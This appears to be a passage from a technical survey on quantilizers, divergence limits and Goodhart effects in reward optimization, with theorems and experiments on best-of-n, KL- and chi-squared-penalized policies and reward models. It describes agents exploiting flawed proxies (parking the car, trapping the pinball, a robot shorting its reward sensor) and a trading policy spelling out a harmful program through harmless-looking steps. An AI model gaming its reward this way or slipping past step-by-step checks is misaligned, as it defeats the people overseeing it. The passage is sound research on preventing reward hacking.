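Taylor raised the harder problem that a trivial choice, such as when to leave the house, might eventually lead to something very good or very bad. People can't foresee which, so they treat the choice as harmless, and the good and bad effects roughly cancel. A sufficiently capable system might be able to predict these effects.

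Suppose that half of all base actions eventually do 1,000 points of good and the other half do 1,000 points of harm. The average effect is zero, but the expected harm, ignoring the good, is 500. The guarantee for a 0.1-quantilizer then allows an expected harm of 5,000, which is more than the worst action could cause. The top tenth could all be harmful actions, because the guarantee doesn't require the quantilizer to preserve the benefits that balanced the harm under the base policy. MIRI's announcement lists this among the situations in which ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

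### Errors in both directions

Carey formalized this weakness in a set of theorems. In this framework, the true reward is the proxy score plus an unknown error, so a negative error means that the proxy overrates an output. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, and the error's average over them is known only to be at least −k. The justification for this bound is that a teacher who leaves something out of the stated goal must demonstrate it properly.

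Taylor's original result covers errors that are never positive. Carey extends it to errors of at most c, for some constant c:

true reward ≥ average proxy score − k/q − c·(1 − q)/q

The last term can be large. In the worked example, k is 0.1 and the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees a true reward of 8.5. If the proxy might also underrate some outputs by 1 point, the guarantee drops by 9 points to −0.5. This happens if the bottom 90% of outputs are each 1 point better than their scores and the top 10% are each 10 points worse. The average error over the base distribution is then 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which is just within the limit, but the quantilizer discards all the underrated outputs and keeps all the overrated ones. A larger q is safer here. With q = 0.5, the guarantee is still 6.3, compared with 4.9 for the base policy. Carey proves that a quantilizer has the best worst-case guarantee in this setting,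 although the best q may be 1.

The result changes if the limit is instead on how much worse an output can be than its score, so that none is more than c points worse but some may be far better. Either full maximization or plain imitation of the base policy then has the best guarantee. With c at 3 in the same example, the maximizer is guaranteed at least 10 − 3 = 7 points, compared with 6.5 for the 0.1-quantilizer and 4.9 for imitation. With c at 6, the guarantees are 4, 3.5 and 4.9. The quantilizer doesn't have the best guarantee in either case because its worst case resembles a mixture of the other two, and a mixture cannot beat the better of its parts.

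If losses and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, imitation is the only policy with any guarantee. Every other policy chooses some output more often than the base policy does and another less often. An adversary can assign an enormous loss to the first and a matching benefit to the second. The two cancel under the base distribution, so the demonstrations look fine, but the new policy can lose any amount.

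These are worst-case theorems, and real errors are not chosen by an adversary. But they show that designers can rely on Taylor's guarantee only if they believe the hidden errors are almost entirely harms, with few hidden benefits that selection could discard. This is plausible for a narrow task where the proxy is a game score and the only thing it fails to account for is a forbidden trick. It is much less plausible for a system that acts freely in the world, where the demonstrated actions have many unmeasured effects, both harmful and beneficial.

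### Repeated decisions

A quantilizer that makes many choices can apply the cap to each choice or to the whole sequence, and the results differ. Taylor illustrates this with two games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that many points. The base policy picks the number uniformly at random. Let q be 12.5%.

Quantilizing the two games separately means choosing a number between 0.875 and 1 in each. The pair then falls in a small square that the base policy reaches once in 64 tries. Quantilizing the pair as a single decision means sampling from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which the base policy reaches once in eight tries. If all the hidden cost lies in the small square, separate quantilization multiplies it by 64 and joint quantilization by 8.

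Separate quantilization has a higher average total than joint quantilization, 1.875 against 1.667, because its cap is weaker. If each game instead used q = 0.354, the combined cap would be 8, the same as for joint quantilization, and the average total would be 1.646. Joint quantilization does slightly better at the same cap because it can accept a low number in one game when the number in the other is high.

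In general, T separate decisions can increase the probability of a sequence by a factor of up to (1/q)^T. With q = 0.1, six decisions can make a sequence one million times more likely. A participant in Altair's discussion made the same point about human-like actions, saying that a chain of 100 actions, each at the 99th percentile, is very different from a single plan at the 99th percentile and can lead somewhere no person would have gone.

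Quantilizing each decision separately keeps the original guarantee if the steps are independent and the cost of a sequence is the sum of the costs of its steps. Each step's cost then grows by at most a factor of 1/q, and so does the total. Taylor warns against assuming that costs add up this way. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share every minute, with a base policy that chooses at random. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as software. A policy could use its trades to spell out a harmful program. No single trade would be more than twice as likely as under the base policy, so adding up the cost of each trade would give a total no more than twice that of random trading. But the probability of the complete sequence would rise from practically zero to one. Quantilizing each trade separately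 would not produce this sequence, but assuming that costs are additive does not rule out policies that would.

In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and its actions affect where it goes next. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty. The designers assume that a reference policy incurs an average penalty of at most 1. The best policy in the worst case, which Kosoy calls quantilal, maximizes

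average reward − η · (largest ratio of new to reference visit frequency, over all states)

Here η is the weight given to the hidden penalty, and later visits count for less than earlier ones. The second term works like the likelihood-ratio cap, but it applies to how often the agent visits each state. There is usually no simple "top fraction" to sample from, because the agent has to pass through some states to reach others and so can't choose its visit frequencies freely.

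Quantilal control keeps many properties of ordinary control. When rewards lose value at a constant rate over time, a quantilal policy needs to depend only on the current state, although it may have to choose actions at random. *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, also by Kosoy, shows how to find one by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. The variables are how often the agent takes each action in each state. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem.

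This result answers the complaint that quantilizers can't handle sequences, but only for environments the designers have fully described. It also assumes that each state has a penalty and that these penalties add up over time, so whether it covers the trading example depends on what counts as a state. If the state includes the contents of the recorded file, the harmful program has its own penalty and the guarantee applies. But the number of possible files doubles with every trade, so even an algorithm that is efficient in the number of states would soon become impossible to run.

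### Gridworld experiments with a corrupt reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents that sometimes observe a false reward. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Their version of a quantilizer uses a score threshold instead of a fixed fraction. It explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

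For a simple class of environments they derive a bound on the loss. Rewards range from 0 to 1, the agent can reach every state and stay in it, and high rewards are common, so that at least half of the states have a true reward of at least one half, and similarly for every other level. A fraction f of the states is corrupt. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the states passes the threshold, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most f/(1 − δ). Otherwise the agent receives at least δ. Its average true reward is therefore at least

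δ · (1 − f/(1 − δ))

This is largest when δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 reward per step compared with an agent that has access to the true reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning can lose nearly 1 per step under the same conditions, because it maximizes observed reward, which may be highest in a corrupt state.

This protection depends on what the agent randomizes over. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment with one good state and one corrupt state, where one action leads to the good state and many lead to the corrupt one. An agent that randomizes over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while a quantilizer that randomizes over states reaches the good one half the time. Sampling among high-scoring policies would have the same weakness as sampling among actions, since many different policies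 might collect their reward from the same corrupt state. The general version of the quantilizer therefore samples among policies that get their reward from separate sets of states, but Everitt and colleagues describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

They tested the simple version in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles with a true reward of 0.1. The comparison agents used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and a softmax variant that chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated value. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

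| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

The Q-learning agent settled on the corrupt tile and observed a reward of about 0.92. The quantilizers observed similar rewards, between 0.84 and 0.98, but earned far more true reward in most settings. Their results varied widely between runs because an agent that happens to choose the corrupt tile earns almost no true reward.

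With two or four goal tiles, the results are close to those of an even choice among the rewarding tiles (0.60 and 0.72 respectively). With one goal tile, an even choice would give 0.45, and two of the three quantilizers did much worse. The worst result came from δ = 0.8, the value the formula gives for one corrupt tile in 25. The grid doesn't satisfy the formula's assumptions, because most of its tiles have low rewards. This kind of randomization works well only when good options outnumber corrupt ones, and the grid with one goal tile had only one of each.

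### Experiments with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on three harder tasks, with recordings of human play as the base distribution. Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate only the demonstrations in the top fraction q by proxy score. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the proxy.

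In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to build up speed to climb out. The true reward is higher for finishing quickly, while the proxy measures how far to the right the car is at each moment. The maximizer parked on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should stay upright and move forward, and the proxy is how far it leans forward at the ankle. The maximizer leaned forward and fell over. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximizer trapped the ball there, where it bounces indefinitely and collects points.

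Quantilizers earned a higher true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but that is true only of the maximizers.

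The pattern also doesn't match the theory. Taylor's guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, the one task of the three where errors can never be positive. But the clearest success came in Hopper, where errors have no limit in either direction. This is probably because leaning forward was correlated with better performance in the human demonstrations, so selecting the ones with the most lean also selected better ones.

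Carey names two sources of error that the theorems ignore. The quantilizers had only a sample of demonstrations instead of the full base distribution, and the networks imitated the selected demonstrations imperfectly. The amount of data may explain part of the difference between tasks. Hopper had 3,835 demonstrations, so the top 1% contained about 38. Mountain Car had 901 and Video Pinball 380, so their top 1% contained only about nine and four. So few examples are a poor basis for training a network, even if they are all good. As with distilled best-of-n, the likelihood-ratio cap does not carry over to a network that only approximates the selected distribution.

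Neither study used a language model or sampled directly from a trained base policy. Both support the claim that a quantilizer resists exploiting a flaw that a maximizer will exploit, but so does imitation. Quantilization is therefore justified only if it beats imitation on the true reward, and only one of Carey's three tasks shows that clearly.

### Quantilizers as maximizers with limited output

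Some critics object that a quantilizer is nearly equivalent to a perfect maximizer that has to specify its strategy in about log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and about 20 bits for q = 0.000001. If they are right, quantilization just amounts to restricting an AI system's output, an approach that many safety researchers consider inadequate.

The argument for equivalence begins with a base distribution that resembles random program code. A strategy that takes 20 bits to write down then appears about once in a million draws. A quantilizer with q near one in a million will do at least as well as the best of these short strategies, because that strategy is common enough to fill the top fraction unless better ones take its place. The converse uses a fixed, long list of random draws from the base distribution. A strategy from the top millionth will probably appear within the first few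 million entries, and its position takes a little over 20 bits to write down. A maximizer with that many bits can therefore match the quantilizer.

The equivalence is in how well the two systems score, which implies little about safety unless the base distribution is specified. If the base is a model of human behaviour and q is one quarter, the equivalent system is a human imitator whose random seed a superintelligence can choose using two bits. In best-of-4, a maximizer likewise uses two bits to pick one of four human-like attempts. It can't produce an unfamiliar program unless one was already among the four. With 20 bits, the maximizer chooses among about a million attempts, some of which may be unlike anything people would normally do. The objection is therefore strongest when q is tiny or when the base distribution contains dangerous strategies.

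### Language models as base distributions

Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) considers using a language model as the base distribution. A designer could train the model on human writing, then prompt it to describe how a good person would carry out a task. Jermyn first questions whether the result should be trusted, since the prompt is also consistent with a writer who only believes that they are good. Asking for an extremely capable person makes the answers more useful but raises the chance of serious harm, for instance from an inventor who overlooks the consequences of a new technology.

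Selection adds to the danger because the chosen answers become less typical of the model as q falls. They might resemble the work of a brilliant biologist on an unusually good day, or come from the model imitating a deceptive AI that pretends to be one. Jermyn concludes that whatever makes a quantilizer more powerful than its base model also makes it more dangerous. A participant in Altair's discussion said that people want help with curing cancer because ordinary human behaviour hasn't achieved it, and that a system restricted to likely human actions is unlikely to achieve it either.

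The computation required is another concern. Selecting the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples and provides log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so a thousand samples provide about 10 bits and a million provide only about 20. Jermyn expects developers would usually get more capability by using the same computation for a larger model or longer training.

A reply to Jermyn argues that this comparison misses the purpose of quantilizers, which are meant to be safer than maximizers when the base distribution is already safe and a small amount of selection is enough, not to make a language model safer than it already is. The reply treats an unsafe base distribution as the more serious problem and suggests that developers could avoid the extra sampling by training a second model on the selected outputs. Each answer would then take less computation but, as with any distilled model, the cap would no longer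 be certain.

Another reply proposes feeding a model's own outputs back into its training data, so that the quality of its work gradually improves in steps that each seem modest. Jermyn still worried that a continuous path might lead from an average human to a dangerous system. Repeated selection also compounds, as it does with best-of-n, so three rounds at q = 0.1 can make an output 1,000 times as likely as it was under the original model.

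Taylor's guarantee depends on the average hidden cost of actions under the base distribution, so a single action can be arbitrarily costly if it is rare enough to keep that average small. One commenter said that the guarantee disappears unless the hidden cost of each action has an upper limit, and Jermyn agreed that useful limits are doubtful, but Taylor's proof doesn't require a limit for each action. Designers do need to know the average cost before they can learn anything from the guarantee, and they can't measure it by sampling if the costly actions are too rare to appear.

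Taylor also suggested a variant called targeted-impact quantilization, which requires low impact only within a restricted domain. According to MIRI's announcement, this variant may capture more of the benefits of maximization without a proportional rise in cost. Jermyn could not see how it differs from ordinary quantilization, since both seemed to lead to the same algorithm.

At q = 0.1 or 0.01, quantilization is about as easy as best-of-n, because developers can draw a batch of answers and choose at random from the best of them. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page calls the method more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, which is too pessimistic for these values of q. For a q too small to reach by sampling, developers would need to train a quantilizer directly, which a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, still describes as an open problem. One proposal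 is a game between two networks, where one chooses actions and the other bets on whether each action came from the trained system or from the base distribution. Large winnings would reveal actions that had become much more likely than under the base distribution.

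## Theory: which proxy errors a limit on divergence can contain

The same KL budget can protect against one proxy's errors but not another's, depending on how large the rare errors are and which outputs they affect.

The simplest model treats the proxy score U as the true reward V plus an error X:

U = V + X

A positive error means the proxy overrates the output, which is the reverse of Carey's sign convention. We assume for now that the error is independent of the true reward, so the proxy is no more likely to overrate bad outputs than good ones.

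### Normal errors

Suppose V and X are both normally distributed with mean zero. Let k be the true reward's share of the total variance:

k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Because X is independent of V, the covariance of V with U is Var(V), so V − kU has zero covariance with U. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence. The average of V − kU is therefore zero at every proxy score, so outputs with a proxy score of u have an average true reward of k·u.

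Each extra point of proxy score thus consists of k points of true reward and 1 − k points of error, however strong the selection. If both variances are 1, best-of-4 raises the average proxy score by 1.46 and the true reward by 0.73. Best-of-1,000 raises them by 4.58 and 2.29. The true reward keeps rising as n grows, but more and more slowly, because the expected maximum of n standard normal draws is at most √(2 ln n). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical result to bound what any selection rule can achieve.

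Even here, the proxy becomes less informative among the selected outputs. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the correlation between U and V within the top fraction falls toward zero, though extremely slowly. A developer who labelled only selected outputs might see almost no relationship between the two scores and wrongly conclude that further selection would not help.

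The normal case doesn't strictly need independence. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a covariance c between the true reward and the error, which changes the true reward's share to

(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c)

This share is negative only if c is negative and larger in size than Var(V). Selection then lowers the true reward from the start, but a modest number of labels would reveal the problem, because the proxy is negatively correlated with the true reward across ordinary outputs.

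### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed variables is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme, not because both are moderately large. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, a very high proxy score almost always comes from a huge error and is weak evidence about the true reward.

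The difference may not show up in ordinary statistics such as variance and correlation. Suppose the true reward is standard normal, and two proxies both have an error variance of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.76 with the true reward. One proxy has normal errors, while the other has errors that exceed x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. The table shows the average true reward when a quantilizer keeps the top fraction by proxy score.

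| Fraction kept | KL divergence (nats) | True reward, normal errors | True reward, power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.0001% | 13.8 | 3.7 | 0.03 |

The proxies are equally useful at 2.3 nats, but at 6.9 nats one yields eight times as much true reward as the other. With power-law errors, the true reward falls back to the base average of zero, so the extra selection is wasted but does not make outputs worse than the base policy's.

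Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general version. If the error is independent of the true reward and heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense), and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the average true reward above a proxy threshold returns to the base average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential and the true reward is unbounded, that average grows without bound. When both the error and the true reward follow power laws, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the outcome depends on the relative thickness of their tails, and that a proxy whose error has the thinner tail becomes an excellent guide to the true reward at the highest proxy scores.

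El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a stopping rule for power-law errors. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward, developers should keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of outputs. A correlation of 0.99 would justify keeping only the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. They derived the rule for a true reward between 0 and 1, and it works poorly for other rewards. In the example above, the rule would require keeping at least the top 87%, but the true reward is highest when roughly the top 8% are kept.

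### Extreme scores at almost no KL cost

Keeping a top fraction spreads the added probability evenly over that fraction. A KL budget also permits policies that concentrate on far rarer outputs, and Kwa and colleagues show how badly this can go. Take a base distribution with heavy-tailed proxy scores, and raise the probability of scoring above some large threshold t to 10/t. Those outputs alone add at least 10 points to the average proxy score. The KL cost is roughly

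(10/t) · ln( (10/t) / P(U > t) )

If P(U > t) is 1/t³, the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000, because the logarithm grows much more slowly than 10/t shrinks. With an exponential tail, the logarithm would grow in proportion to t and the divergence would stay near 10 nats. For any heavy-tailed proxy, then, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Its true reward hardly differs from the base policy's, because at t = 1,000,000 it has changed only one output in 100,000.

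This part of the argument doesn't require independence, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training might produce a different one. A bounded proxy score rules the problem out. Clipping is a simple way to bound the score, but it can create a new error when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. For instance, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards gets the same penalty for every loss beyond the limit, however large.

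Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores on Llama's responses looked approximately normal. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats, a large divergence for a gain of only about 0.02 points in average reward.

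If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the theory predicts no overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, but they say other reward models may have heavier tails than the two they tested.

### Errors that depend on the true reward

Once errors can depend on quality, light tails are no longer enough. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal. Outputs between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored exactly. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality. But a score of 5 is several thousand times more likely to come from a mediocre output with a lucky error than from an output that really is worth 5. As selection increases, the true reward levels off instead of growing. (They give the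 limit as 0. It is actually 1, because the better mediocre outputs need less luck to reach a given score.)

Dependence between the error and the true reward can also cause unlimited harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a proxy whose error has the same mean and variance at every level of true reward, but a heavier tail for worse outputs. Maximizing this proxy drives the true reward toward minus infinity. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a case where large errors go with low true reward, and there the true reward falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. So the rule that lighter tails are safer also assumes that the error is independent of the true reward.

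A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggests how such errors might arise. They tuned a toy recommender system with a test score that underestimated how far recommendations change a user's preferences. Across 100,000 settings, the test score correlated at 0.8 with the true score. The setting with the best test score had a true score of only 986, although a true score of 56,539 was available.

### One rare failure under three limits

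The case that worries designers most is a dependent error of this kind, a rare and harmful output that the proxy rates highly. Suppose the base policy fails in this way once in 10,000 answers. Best-of-64 can return a failure only if at least one of its 64 draws is a failure, which happens with probability

1 − 0.9999⁶⁴ = 0.64%

Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats. Now consider any policy at all with the same divergence. For a given failure rate f, the KL divergence is lowest when the policy multiplies the probability of every failure by one factor and of every other output by another, which gives

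KL = f · ln(f / 0.0001) + (1 − f) · ln((1 − f) / 0.9999)

At f = 0.42 the first term is 3.50 and the second is −0.32, for a total of 3.19, so the exact solution for 3.17 nats is just under 0.42. A policy that fails about 42% of the time can therefore satisfy the same KL budget as one that fails at most 0.64% of the time. A KL budget alone would guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.64% only if it were about 0.02 nats, roughly a tenth of the divergence of best-of-2.

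The 42% is a worst case, but ordinary optimization can reach it. The exponential tilt, which is the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, multiplies the odds of a failure by e^(gap/λ), where the gap is how much higher the proxy scores failures than everything else. A gap of 8.9λ is enough to reach 42%.

The chi-squared divergence lies between these two limits. It is the average, over base outputs, of the squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1. Squaring gives large ratios more weight than KL does, since KL uses only their logarithms. Adding 1 to the divergence gives the average likelihood ratio over the new policy's own outputs. For best-of-n this average is n²/(2n − 1), or 32.3 at n = 64. If the base policy's failure rate is 0.0001, a policy with failure rate f has an average ratio of at least f²/0.0001 + (1 − f)²/0.9999. Limiting the average to 32.3 therefore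 limits f to about 5.6%.

| Limit, set at best-of-64's own value | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of at most 64 | 0.64% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 31.3 | 5.6% |
| KL divergence of at most 3.17 nats | 42% |

All three belong to the Rényi family, at orders infinity, 2 and 1. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* responds to the Catastrophic Goodhart result by proving that a budget of any order above 1 keeps the average proxy score finite for a broad class of heavy tails, though not for power laws. For best-of-n, the proxy's gain grows at most as a power of ln n. These theorems limit how much the proxy score can rise, but they don't imply that the true reward rises.

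### Coverage and the cost of a larger n

A guarantee about the true reward must account for the proxy's accuracy. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure accuracy by ε², the proxy's average squared error over base outputs. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and a known maximum, but do not assume independence.

Their other quantity is coverage, which describes how well the base policy already produces good answers. To measure it, they pick a good policy for comparison and calculate its average likelihood ratio, C, which is small if good answers are common under the base distribution. They prove that any selection method, however much computation it uses, falls short of the good policy by at least ¼·√(C·ε²) on some problems.

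For best-of-n, the shortfall is at most about

C/n + √(n·ε²)

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows, because a larger batch is also more likely to contain an answer that the proxy badly overrates. It comes from a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz): the average size of the error under a new policy is at most the square root of that policy's average likelihood ratio times ε². For best-of-n the average ratio never exceeds n.

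Best-of-n can actually incur a loss on the order of the second term. Suppose ε² = 0.0001 and n = 64, and the proxy overrates one in every 64 base outputs by 0.08 points and scores the rest correctly. If it ranks the overrated outputs highest, best-of-64 returns one of them 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that for every n, some proxy with the same ε² causes a loss of this order, which doubles when n quadruples.

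Raising n improves the search for good answers but also increases exposure to errors, so no value of n is ideal in general. Even with the best n, the worst-case loss is proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.001 gives a loss of 0.01 instead of 0.001. However, if the good policy's *largest* likelihood ratio is small, not just its average, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal.

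### Chi-squared in place of KL

The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, called inference-time pessimism, maximizes the proxy score minus β times half the chi-squared divergence. The best policy under this penalty is

P_new(y) = P_base(y) · max(0, (score(y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL penalty gives weights that grow exponentially with the score, whereas these grow in a straight line. If scores run from 0 to R, no output can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely, so the penalty also acts as a likelihood-ratio cap. Under a KL penalty of the same strength, the ratio can approach e^(R/β).

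In the one-in-10,000 example, suppose the proxy gives failures a score of 1 and everything else 0, and β is 0.1. The KL-penalized policy then fails 69% of the time, compared with 0.11% for the chi-squared-penalized policy. For small changes to the policy the two penalties are nearly identical, so the gap comes entirely from how they penalize large ratios.

To sample from this policy, the algorithm draws n base outputs and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then accepts or rejects each output in turn, with an acceptance probability proportional to the output's weight. It needs a number of draws proportional to R/β, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the same procedure for a KL penalty needs a number exponential in R/β. With β set to ε/√C, the shortfall is at most a constant times √(C·ε²), which matches the lower bound for any method. Drawing more samples cannot push performance below this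 guarantee, because β, not n, sets the strength of optimization.

In experiments with Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the base policy, best-of-n and inference-time pessimism differed most clearly with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base policy, while inference-time pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With stronger reward models, the difference between the two methods was often within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because answers were either right or wrong. The ideal policy then raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is the case where best-of-n does well. They chose the best β for their method but held n fixed, so tuning may explain some of its advantage.

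The same penalty can be used in training. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a chi-squared term to direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The change takes one line of code and gives a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover a single good policy, whereas the standard method needs data that cover every policy it might learn. They say it is unclear how to choose the best β from data.

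A related guarantee uses the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward across base outputs. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that, with gains measured in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a part uncorrelated with it, and the chi-squared divergence limits how far the second part can rise. The proof does not require independence or light tails. For a proxy with normally distributed scores and a correlation of r = 0.9, the formula guarantees a gain of 0.59 standard deviations for best-of-4 and 0.66 for best-of-16, but does not guarantee any gain for best-of-64. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes the corresponding training penalty, whose weight is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so the penalty becomes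 stronger as the correlation weakens.

### What developers can check

| Assumption | Result that needs it | Check on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed proxy scores | A KL budget limits the proxy's gain | Score many base outputs; no labels needed, but the far tail stays unseen |
| Error independent of true reward | True reward keeps rising when errors are light-tailed | Labels can refute it but can't confirm it for rare outputs |
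| Known ε² or correlation r | Coverage and correlation guarantees | Estimate from labelled base outputs; rare large errors are easy to miss |
| Known coverage C of a good policy | Best choice of β | No direct check, since the good policy is unknown |
| Known base failure rate | Bound on failures under a likelihood-ratio cap | Label base outputs; the cap itself follows from n |

Rare failures make most of these checks unreliable. A failure that occurs in one of every 10,000 outputs, and that the proxy overrates by 1 point, adds 0.0001 to ε². But a sample of 1,000 labelled outputs has a 90% chance of containing no such failure, in which case developers would overestimate the proxy's accuracy. They would need about 30,000 random labels for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

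*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses how many labels it takes to repair such a proxy. In its model, the proxy overrates many distinct bad outputs, and each label corrects only the labelled output's score. Suppose 100 bad outputs together make up one in 10,000 of the base model's answers. The paper's theorem implies that even after 700,000 labels on base outputs, there is a 95% chance that strong optimization would still produce bad outputs at least a tenth of the time.

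The proposed remedy is to label outputs from a model optimized against the proxy, with extra weight on its rarer outputs. About 1,500 labels are then enough in the same example. Both numbers are probably too high, because a real reward model would generalize from one corrected example to similar ones. The method also assumes that the true reward stays within a certain distance of the proxy, which developers usually can't verify. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, labels chosen this way reduced reward hacking, while labels on base outputs did not.

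## Language-model experiments: when more selection lowers the true reward

Theory shows that strong selection can lower the true reward, but only experiments can show when this happens with real language models. These experiments need many true-reward labels, because some important answers appear only once in thousands of draws. To avoid the cost of human labels, Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model to supply the true reward, and several later studies have used the same design.

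### A gold reward model in place of human judges

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Gao and colleagues used it to score pairs of answers to the same prompt and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons, trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of them and kept the rest for validation. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

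The researchers then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. They used best-of-n with n up to 60,000, and reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each update small. They scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy's scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, but the average gold score rose at first and then fell.

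Results for individual questions are less regular. The table shows the answers best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
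| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

### Estimating the true reward at every n

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, derived the formula that lets researchers use one labelled batch for every n. Take N answers and rank them by proxy score from worst to best. The answer at rank i wins a subset of size n if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. Its weight is therefore the share of subsets that it wins:

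weight of rank i = C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is the weighted sum of the true rewards. In this five-answer example, the proxy overrates the answer it ranks highest.

| Rank by proxy | True reward | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
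| 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

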